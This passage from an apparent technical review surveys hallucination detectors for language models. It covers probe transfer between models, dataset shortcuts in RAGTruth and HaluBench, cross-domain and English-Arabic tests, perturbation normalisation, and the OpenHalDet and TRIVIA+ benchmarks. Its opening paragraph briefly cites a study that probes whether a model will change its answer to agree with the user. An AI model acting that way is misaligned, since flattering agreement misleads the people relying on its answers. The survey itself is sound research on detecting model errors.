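Transfer was weaker when the label depended on the target model's behaviour. Alpman and Altun moved probes between models to predict whether a model will change its answer to agree with the user. AUROC fell from 78% to 71% for the simplest probe and from 82% to 62% for logistic regression. Part of the loss came from labels that no longer applied, because the models often behaved differently on the same prompt. In hallucination detection, the label depends on the text when the detector judges whether a finished answer is true, and on the model when it predicts whether the model is about to make a mistake.

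### Adapting ACT-ViT with labels

ACT-ViT has one vision transformer shared across language models and a linear adapter for each model. Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained it on 15 model-dataset combinations, using Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with five datasets. Training on all 15 together took less than three hours on one GPU.

To add an unfamiliar model, Fabrizio and Guy froze the shared network and trained only a new adapter on that model's labelled answers. They report that this outperformed standard probes, and they take the result as a sign that the frozen network had learned patterns of truthfulness that don't depend on the model.

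That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of those patterns. A standard probe uses one layer and one token, while ACT-ViT uses activations from many layers and tokens. The adapter also trains on the new model's labels, so it can learn to convert whatever signal that model has into a form the frozen network can already use. A useful control would be a frozen network trained on shuffled labels. If a new adapter worked equally well with that network, the benefit would come from the architecture rather than from anything the original models had in common.

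LOS-Net also needed labelled answers to detect hallucinations well in a new model. Fabrizio and Guy report much better direct transfer for a different task, detecting whether a text was in a model's training data.

### What each route requires

The table sorts the methods by what they need from the new model, apart from access to its trace. The scores come from different tasks and models, so they don't rank the methods by accuracy.

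| Method | Labelled source data | Needed from the new model | Result on the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALMES | One model | Nothing, but the layers and heads must match | AUROC of 80.0% and 85.7% |
| CHORD | Several models, trained jointly | Nothing | Average AUROC of 80.4% |
| Rotation | One model | States for 600 unlabelled sentences that the source also reads | AUROC of 82% on TruthfulQA |
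| LOTUS with alignment | One model | Unlabelled answers that the source also reads | AUROC of 77.3% to 87.4% |
| OmniProbe | One model | Unlabelled answers that the source also reads | AUROC of 89.9% to 93.0% for individual words, with LLaVA as the source |
| ACT-ViT | Several models, trained jointly | Labelled answers for a new adapter | Better than standard probes |

Joint training takes more work on the source models and less on the new one. It makes sense for someone who expects to monitor many models, but someone replacing a single model may need only a map. Unlabelled answers are easy to collect because the new model can generate as many as necessary.

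Training a probe on a few labelled examples from the target model can work as well as mapping one from another model. Alpman and Altun estimate that a probe moved from one source model performs about as well as one trained on 21 labelled examples from the target on TruthfulQA, and 57 on the mathematics task. If the original labelled texts are still available, they recommend running the new model over them and training a fresh probe. For hallucinations, the drawback is that the old texts contain another model's mistakes. Lee, Seo and Lim found that a detector fitted to supplied answers can fail on answers the model generates itself.

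## Tests on unfamiliar tasks, datasets and languages

A detector can fail on a new task, subject or language even when the language model stays the same. For example, the neurons that Vaddi and Vaddi selected in one domain averaged only 56% AUROC in the others. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) concluded that every detector they tested performed close to chance outside its training data, and that a shortcut explained much of a leading detector's performance on familiar data.

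### A shortcut in RAGTruth

The leading detector was ReDeEP, which looks for contextual hallucinations by comparing how much a model draws on the supplied text with how much it draws on its own memory. The context score measures the attention that "copying heads", which reproduce earlier text, pay to the supplied text. The memory score measures how much the feed-forward parts change the residual stream, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the representations before and after. *ReDeEP* (2024) combines the two in a regression, which amounts to

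score = a × memory score − b × context score

with positive a and b. A model that relies on memory and neglects the source gets a high score.

ReDeEP's AUROC on RAGTruth answers from LLaMA-2-7B-Chat is 73.2% across all three tasks combined, but lower on each task separately. Dubanowska and colleagues found that it was 63.6% on question answering, 57.7% on summaries and 39.5% on data-to-text, which is worse than guessing.

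This can happen because the tasks have very different hallucination rates. In data-to-text, the model describes a business from a record in JSON, a format made of field names and values, and most of the descriptions contain an error. The precision and recall figures in the audit imply these counts for the 450 test answers:

| Task | Hallucinated | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text | 123 | 27 |
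| Questions | 52 | 98 |
| Summaries | 51 | 99 |

Dubanowska and colleagues built a naive classifier that flags every data-to-text answer and nothing else. It flags 123 of the 226 hallucinated answers (54.4%) and does not flag 197 of the 224 correct ones (87.9%). For a yes-or-no classifier, AUROC is the average of these two percentages, 71.2%. On the same data, SAPLMA scored 70.4% and the two versions of ReDeEP scored 73.2% and 74.6%. On answers from LLaMA-2-13B, the naive classifier scored 80.9%, and the two versions of ReDeEP scored 81.8% and 82.4%.

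The counts also show that about 73% of the pairs of a hallucinated and a correct answer combine two different tasks. The published scores imply that ReDeEP ranks about 80% of those pairs correctly, but only 55% of the pairs within a task, so its pooled score comes mostly from comparisons between tasks. Within-question AUROC removes the same kind of distortion between questions by comparing only answers to the same question.

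Any detector that uses hidden states can learn this shortcut. A logistic regression on the last layer's state at the last token identified the JSON prompts perfectly. The dataset's creators reported each task separately, so the dataset isn't at fault. The shortcut also doesn't explain every good result on RAGTruth, since Rathmayr and colleagues' probes still scored 77% to 87% on questions and summaries taken separately.

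### Simple probes, and what happened when they moved

Dubanowska and colleagues then compared ReDeEP with classifiers on the raw activations of single layers and on sparse-autoencoder features from layers 12 to 15 of LLaMA-2-7B. The table shows AUROC in percent for that model.

| Detector | Questions | Data-to-text | Summaries | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 63.6 | 39.5 | 57.7 | 73.2 |
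| SAPLMA | 57.0 | 54.8 | 59.6 | 74.9 |
| Logistic regression | 69.0 | 65.6 | 63.8 | 79.5 |
| Random forest | 68.2 | 52.3 | 64.1 | 69.9 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 71.1 | 63.9 | 61.8 | 71.1 |

Neither ReDeEP nor the autoencoder features consistently beat logistic regression. Logistic regression beat ReDeEP on every task, while the autoencoder features did slightly better than logistic regression on questions but worse on the other two tasks. The comparison slightly favours the simple probes because their figures come from whichever layer scored best. With LLaMA-3-8B, however, ReDeEP's pooled score of 75.3% beat logistic regression's 70.0%, and a random forest beat both with 82.2%.

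All the detectors did badly on new tasks. Logistic regression scored between 45% and 56% when Dubanowska and colleagues trained it on one RAGTruth task and tested it on another. They also tested detectors trained on RAGTruth on SQuAD, where LLaMA-3-70B labelled the model's answers by comparing them with the reference answers. With LLaMA-2-7B, the AUROC was 51.4% for logistic regression, 50.3% for the random forest, 48.5% for the autoencoder features and 55.2% for SAPLMA. Logistic regression trained on SQuAD reached 68.6%.

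ReDeEP scored 51.6% on SQuAD. Its results on Dolly, a second collection of answers based on supplied text, are more informative because they show how ReDeEP, whose settings have to be tuned, performs when tuned on a different dataset. With LLaMA-3-8B, its AUROC on Dolly was 62.2% with settings tuned on Dolly and 50.1% with settings tuned on RAGTruth.

The way the audit calculated AUROC makes these results weaker evidence than they appear. For logistic regression, the random forest and the autoencoder features, the published values almost always equal the average of the recall on hallucinated answers and the recall on correct ones. AUROC reduces to this average when it is calculated from yes-or-no verdicts instead of the underlying scores. A detector could then rank every answer perfectly and still get exactly 50%, if its threshold were so low for the new data that it flagged everything. The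 autoencoder classifier flagged every answer, or all but one, in all six transfers between tasks, so its scores of 50% could reflect either a misplaced threshold or a missing signal.

That objection doesn't apply to SAPLMA, whose AUROC is computed from its scores. Its AUROC averaged 55% over the six transfers, ranging from 46% to 65%, so the audit's conclusion has some independent support. But the audit's probes on raw activations used only the last token of each answer. Rathmayr and colleagues averaged over all the answer's tokens, and their probes transferred from RAGTruth to HaluEval with an AUROC of 64% to 94%, depending on the task.

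Dubanowska and colleagues accept that some detectors may transfer between particular datasets or under a narrower definition of hallucination. They recommend that researchers compare every new detector with a naive classifier and a linear probe, tune it on one dataset and test it on another, and check whether it handles negation. The negation check comes from Levinstein and Herrmann, who found that SAPLMA's accuracy fell to chance when they negated the test sentences.

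### Answers that give themselves away

RAGTruth's shortcut is in the prompt, but a dataset can also have one in its answers. Volodichev and colleagues looked for this kind of shortcut in HaluBench, a collection of 14,900 answers from six sources. Two thirds of the answers come from HaluEval, where most faithful answers are short names and most hallucinated ones are long sentences. Word count alone gives an AUROC of 97.0% on the HaluEval answers and 72.0% on the whole collection.

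They also trained a classifier on TF-IDF, a standard way of turning a text into weighted word counts:

weight = count in this answer × ln(number of answers / number of answers with the word)

A word that appears in every answer has a weight of zero, while one that appears in 10 of 1,000 answers has a weight of 4.6 each time it occurs. (Software often uses a slightly smoothed version.) The classifier reached 84.2% without the question or the source text, which it would have needed to check whether an answer was supported.

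Volodichev and colleagues removed the length cue by keeping equal numbers of faithful and hallucinated HaluEval answers at every length, which left only 1,108 of the 10,000. They also put near-identical source texts in the same split. The table shows how well the answer text still predicts hallucination, as AUROC in percent.

| Baseline | HaluBench, unfiltered | HaluBench, filtered | TRIVIA+ | RAGTruth questions |
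|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 72.7 | 58.0 | 57.4 | 70.2 |
| TF-IDF | 84.2 | 66.3 | 65.8 | 72.6 |

With the 4-billion-parameter proxy, Volodichev and colleagues' seven attention features did about as well as the word-count baseline on filtered HaluBench and TRIVIA+, and beat it by 11 points on RAGTruth's questions. Their hidden-state and sink features beat the word-count baseline by more than ten points on all three benchmarks.

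The length cue also matters for other results on HaluEval. For example, Aiersilan's raw attention entropy has an AUROC of up to 94%, but this entropy tends to rise with the length of the answer. An AUROC of 90% or more on unfiltered HaluEval questions is hard to interpret unless the researchers also report the AUROC of answer length alone.

### Attention detectors in six domains

Volodichev and colleagues used the filtered collection to test whether published attention detectors work in domains they were not fitted to. Qwen3-8B read every example under teacher forcing, and each detector produced a single score in a fixed direction:

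- **RAUQ** combines token probabilities with the attention that selected heads pay to the previous token, and needs no labels.
- **INTRYGUE** combines entropy with a sink rate, the attention that copying heads pay to the opening marker. The test also included the sink rate alone.
- **LLM-Check** measures how much tokens attend to themselves in one chosen layer.
- **TOHA** compares the shapes of the attention graphs of the prompt and the answer.
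- **Lookback Lens** appears in a reduced form that averages the lookback ratios of at most ten heads. The original fits a weight to every head.

All detectors except RAUQ used about 150 labelled answers per source to choose one setting, such as the layer or the heads. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, of each detector when fitted on the five other sources.

| Tested on | RAUQ | INTRYGUE | Sink rate | LLM-Check | TOHA | Lookback Lens |
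|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 58 | 89 | 80 | 59 | 68 | 71 |
| CovidQA | 67 | 77 | 72 | 63 | 59 | 54 |
| PubMedQA | 66 | 55 | 53 | 45 | 44 | 40 |
| FinanceBench | 52 | 48 | 49 | 46 | 46 | 47 |
| DROP | 66 | 41 | 56 | 56 | 60 | 53 |
| HaluEval | 85 | 92 | 91 | 71 | 55 | 52 |
| Average | 66 | 67 | 67 | 57 | 55 | 53 |

When Volodichev and colleagues fitted each detector on a single source, INTRYGUE lost an average of about one point on the other five, and the sink rate lost four. Lookback Lens lost about 15 points, falling to 51%. With heads chosen on CovidQA, it scored 65% on that dataset but 31% on RAGTruth, so the ratio that indicated hallucination on CovidQA indicated correctness on RAGTruth.

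Stable scores can still be poor, though. RAUQ has nothing to fit and INTRYGUE has only the number of heads, so changing the fitting data can have little effect on either. INTRYGUE scored between 38% and 41% on DROP, a set of questions that often require arithmetic, wherever it was fitted, including on DROP itself, because its direction is wrong there. On FinanceBench, which uses company filings, no detector exceeded 53% under any fitting. With 138 to 166 test answers per domain, a typical score could be off by about nine points either way, but an error of that size can't explain the gap between 41% and 92%.

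### Between English and Arabic

Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) report more encouraging evidence in *CrossHallu*. They kept the language model fixed and changed the language, the dataset or both. Their features come from HalluShift, a detector by Dasgupta and colleagues (2025). HalluShift is based on the assumption that a model's internal states change differently from layer to layer when it makes up an answer.

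For the first group of features, the program applies softmax to the hidden state at every second layer. It then compares each selected layer with the next by cosine similarity and Wasserstein distance. Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance, so moving 0.5 of the weight by two places takes one unit of work. For the second group, the program applies both measures to the attention weights of every second layer.

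A third group of features summarises the highest and lowest token probabilities at each step, using statistics such as percentiles and the average change between steps. Averaging over tokens leaves about 76 numbers for a 32-layer model. Most are comparisons of a model with itself, so they depend less on absolute values than raw hidden states do.

Alansari and colleagues used 772 TruthfulQA questions in English, the same questions in Arabic, and HalluScore, a set of 827 Arabic questions on subjects such as culture, religion and mathematics. GPT-4o labelled the answers and agreed with a human annotator on 91% of 180 sampled answers. A small neural network made the predictions. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over six runs. ALLaM and SILMA are specialised for Arabic, and the other models are multilingual.

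| Trained on → tested on | ALLaM-7B | SILMA-9B | Phi-4-mini | Ministral-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Aya-23-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English → English | 69.9 | 70.0 | 67.3 | 71.5 | 69.8 | 82.9 | 71.9 |
| Arabic → Arabic | 64.7 | 78.9 | 77.6 | 79.4 | 70.6 | 76.0 | 74.5 |
| HalluScore → HalluScore | 63.6 | 63.2 | 57.0 | 69.1 | 76.2 | 79.8 | 68.1 |
| English → Arabic | 50.7 | 43.3 | 78.0 | 63.4 | 66.7 | 73.4 | 62.6 |
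| Arabic → English | 57.3 | 43.9 | 66.0 | 66.4 | 59.7 | 57.3 | 58.4 |
| Arabic → HalluScore | 54.5 | 65.7 | 71.8 | 70.5 | 70.6 | 86.5 | 69.9 |
| HalluScore → Arabic | 44.4 | 74.4 | 70.1 | 74.1 | 70.3 | 72.0 | 67.6 |
| English → HalluScore | 57.7 | 57.8 | 63.6 | 67.1 | 68.2 | 75.6 | 65.0 |
| HalluScore → English | 61.5 | 55.8 | 64.6 | 62.5 | 57.6 | 50.8 | 58.8 |

Changing the language lowered scores by 12 to 14 points on average, while changing the dataset within Arabic lowered them much less. Phi-4-mini's scores barely fell in either direction between the two versions of TruthfulQA. SILMA's scores dropped below 50% in both directions, but its detectors transferred well between the Arabic datasets. Alansari and colleagues suggest that multilingual models represent the two languages more similarly, and their plots of the features support this. ALLaM's detectors failed in most transfers, but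 they were also weak on familiar data.

The transfers between languages involved some adaptation. Arabic answers have lower and more varied token probabilities, so the researchers rescaled each feature by the rank of its values within each language. The median becomes zero in both languages, whether it was 0.6 or 0.8 before. This needs no labels, but it does need a batch of answers from the new language, so it can't be done when a detector has only its first Arabic answer.

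The HalluScore results are less certain than the small variation between runs suggests, because the models answered few of its questions correctly. Phi-4-mini's F1 of 97.77% in every run is the score a classifier would get by flagging all 206 test answers as hallucinated when 197 are hallucinated and nine are correct. The same calculation gives 12 correct answers for Aya and 16 for SILMA. Phi-4-mini's apparent gain from training on TruthfulQA, from 57.0% to 71.8%, therefore depends on how the detector ranked nine correct answers. Alansari and colleagues attribute the weaker transfer of detectors trained on HalluScore to its harder and more ambiguous questions, but a shortage of correct training examples would have the same effect.

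The hidden-state comparisons were the strongest group overall, but not in every test. On English TruthfulQA, the hidden-state and attention groups each averaged 69% when used alone, and the probability group averaged 64%. On the Arabic version, the hidden-state group averaged 71%, attention 65% and probability 64%. Alansari and colleagues also measured how much the trained detector's score fell when they shuffled the values of one group at a time. Within a language, the detector depended mostly on the hidden-state group, but between languages all three groups had small and similar effects. Probability features were the least reliable on their own and helped mainly in combination.

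### Comparing an answer with its neighbours

Rescaling by language assumes that the user knows which answers belong together. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, found a way to correct each answer separately. They studied three scores that need no training. One of them, the hidden score, measures how far the hidden states of a text's m tokens spread out:

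hidden score = (1/m) × Σ ln λᵢ

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products between every pair of token states. The other two were matrix entropy, which measures how evenly these eigenvalues are spread, and the attention score, which measures how much tokens attend to themselves.

The test used templated numerical answers to three kinds of question: multiplication, the years of historical events, and how often a word appears in a list. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct processed correct answers and answers with errors of three sizes. For the largest errors, the hidden score's AUROC was 92% on multiplication, 69% on history, 53% on counting, and 57% on all three together.

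The drop on mixed data comes largely from differences in baseline scores between subjects. Suppose correct answers score 10 in multiplication, 20 in dates and 30 in a third subject, and wrong answers always score 2 points more. The detector is perfect within each subject. Across all three, it orders only six of the nine pairs of wrong and correct answers correctly, because a wrong multiplication, for example, scores 12 and ranks below a correct date, which scores 20. With more subjects, the share of correctly ordered pairs gets closer to 50%.

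Yeats and colleagues call their remedy perturbation normalisation. They change the number in the answer by −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5, run the model over each altered version, and compute

normalised score = (score − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the six altered versions' scores. In their slides, the example is "What is 4 × 3?". If the answer is 12, all the altered versions are wrong. Suppose the answer has a hidden score of 10 and the altered versions have 12, 11, 13, 12, 11 and 13. Their mean is 12 and their standard deviation 0.82, so the normalised score is −2.4. If the answer is 11, one of the altered versions is the correct 12, and the original no longer stands out. With a score of 12 against altered scores of 12, 11, 13, 10, 12 and 13, the result is 0.2.

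On the smallest errors in the mixed data, normalisation raised the hidden score's AUROC from 56% to 96%, matrix entropy's from 55% to 96% and the attention score's from 55% to 89%. The fall from 92% to 57% was measured on larger errors, so these gains do not simply reverse the drop caused by mixing the data.

The method removes differences between individual questions as well as between subjects, because it compares each answer with other answers to the same question. Before normalisation, the hidden score reached only 88%, 66% and 51% on small errors within the three subjects, whereas the normalised score reached 96% on the mixture. Comparing answers to the same question would not help a detector that had only learned which questions are hard.

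The results may not carry over to ordinary text, because nearby wrong answers are easy to generate for a number but not for a sentence in a summary. Yeats and colleagues suggest using another language model to locate the answer. The method also requires six extra passes, and the published scores come from whichever of 32 layers did best on the test data. It can't catch a falsehood the model has learned, because that answer would stand out from nearby ones just as a true answer does.

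The three scores also respond differently to other kinds of error. On the mixed data, the hidden score detected irrelevant answers with an AUROC of 94%, but its AUROC was 3% on answers that contradict themselves, because it ranked nearly all of them below the correct ones. Matrix entropy detected the contradictions perfectly, but its AUROC was 39% on answers that stop too early. A score fitted to one kind of hallucination can therefore rank almost all hallucinations of another kind below correct answers, even on the same questions.

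### OpenHalDet

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets, including question answering, summaries, mathematics, code, calls to software tools and multilingual questions. Every detector judges the same answers, which the language models write from standard prompts. GPT-4o-mini labels each answer as correct, hallucinated or an abstention, and the benchmark discards abstentions. Each detector may use only the text, probabilities or internal states that its type of access allows.

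The main results cover two Llama and two Qwen3 models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over the four models, for five detectors. The version of SelfCheckGPT in the table uses BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. MIND is a classifier trained without human labels on hidden states recorded during generation.

| Task | SelfCheckGPT | Perplexity | ICR Probe | SAPLMA | MIND |
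|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 67 | 70 | 60 | 78 | 77 |
| Answers from retrieved text | 58 | 69 | 57 | 75 | 73 |
| Summaries | 59 | 58 | 56 | 63 | 64 |
| Mathematics | 66 | 71 | 60 | 78 | 79 |
| Science | 68 | 59 | 58 | 74 | 80 |
| Code | 62 | 61 | 60 | 67 | 61 |
| Tool calls | 72 | 77 | 61 | 89 | 89 |
| Multilingual questions | 64 | 70 | 60 | 69 | 74 |

SAPLMA and MIND, which both learn from full hidden states, perform best across tasks, though neither is strong on summaries or code. Access to internal states doesn't guarantee a good detector. ICR Probe, which uses one number per layer, did worse than perplexity on every task, although its AUROC was 73% to 84% in its original paper. With Llama-3.2-3B, detectors with access to internal states averaged 65.9%, slightly below those that use probabilities (66.5%) or only text (66.1%).

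Some of the weaker scores may be too high. None of the 544 scores in the main results is below 50%, but more than a dozen are less than one point above it. Detectors with no signal should score just below 50% about as often as just above it. The scores below 50% are missing possibly because the direction of some scores was chosen after the test results were known, which would hide reversals like INTRYGUE's on DROP.

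Li and colleagues split every dataset into its own training, validation and test sets, so the table doesn't measure transfer. SAPLMA's 89% on tool calls, for example, comes from a classifier trained on tool calls. The benchmark shows that a method can be refitted successfully for many tasks, whereas Dubanowska and colleagues tested whether a classifier still works without refitting. SAPLMA's good results here therefore don't contradict its poor ones in the audit.

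### TRIVIA+

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, list seven properties that a benchmark should have:

1. hallucinations that a model produced naturally
2. test labels checked by people
3. long source texts
4. training labels with realistic errors
5. both claims that contradict the source and claims that it doesn't mention
6. answers from several language models
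7. several subject areas

None of the 23 benchmarks they reviewed has all seven, so they built TRIVIA+. It contains 3,224 answers, 35% of them hallucinated, from Gemma-7B, Mixtral 8x7B and an unnamed commercial model. Annotators labelled each sentence, and up to six people checked each answer. The source texts average 9,300 characters, compared with 1,300 for RAGTruth's questions and 344 for HaluEval's.

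To find enough hallucinations, Chen and colleagues kept only questions where the commercial model's answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1 against the reference. They did not change the answers, but because of this selection, the 35% rate is a poor estimate of how often these models hallucinate in ordinary use.

Hallucinations that a model was instructed to invent can be much easier to detect than natural ones. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a text classifier that reached an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval, which contains invented hallucinations, but only 66% to 69% on RAGTruth and TRIVIA+, which contain natural ones. When they plotted the answers by meaning, HaluEval's hallucinations formed a separate group, while the natural ones were mixed in with the correct answers.

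Chen and colleagues found that trained detectors can be effective on natural hallucinations, but that prompting a language model to judge the answer is competitive. Similarly, Volodichev and colleagues found that their best judge on TRIVIA+ lost only to detectors that included hidden states or the full set of sinks.

TRIVIA+ also includes four sets of training labels that deliberately contain errors. In some sets the errors are random, and in others they depend on the example, as when an annotator or a model judge repeatedly misses the same kind of subtle mistake. Chen and colleagues found that example-dependent errors significantly reduced detection performance. Random errors tend to cancel out as the training set grows, but a detector can learn to repeat a judge's consistent mistakes.
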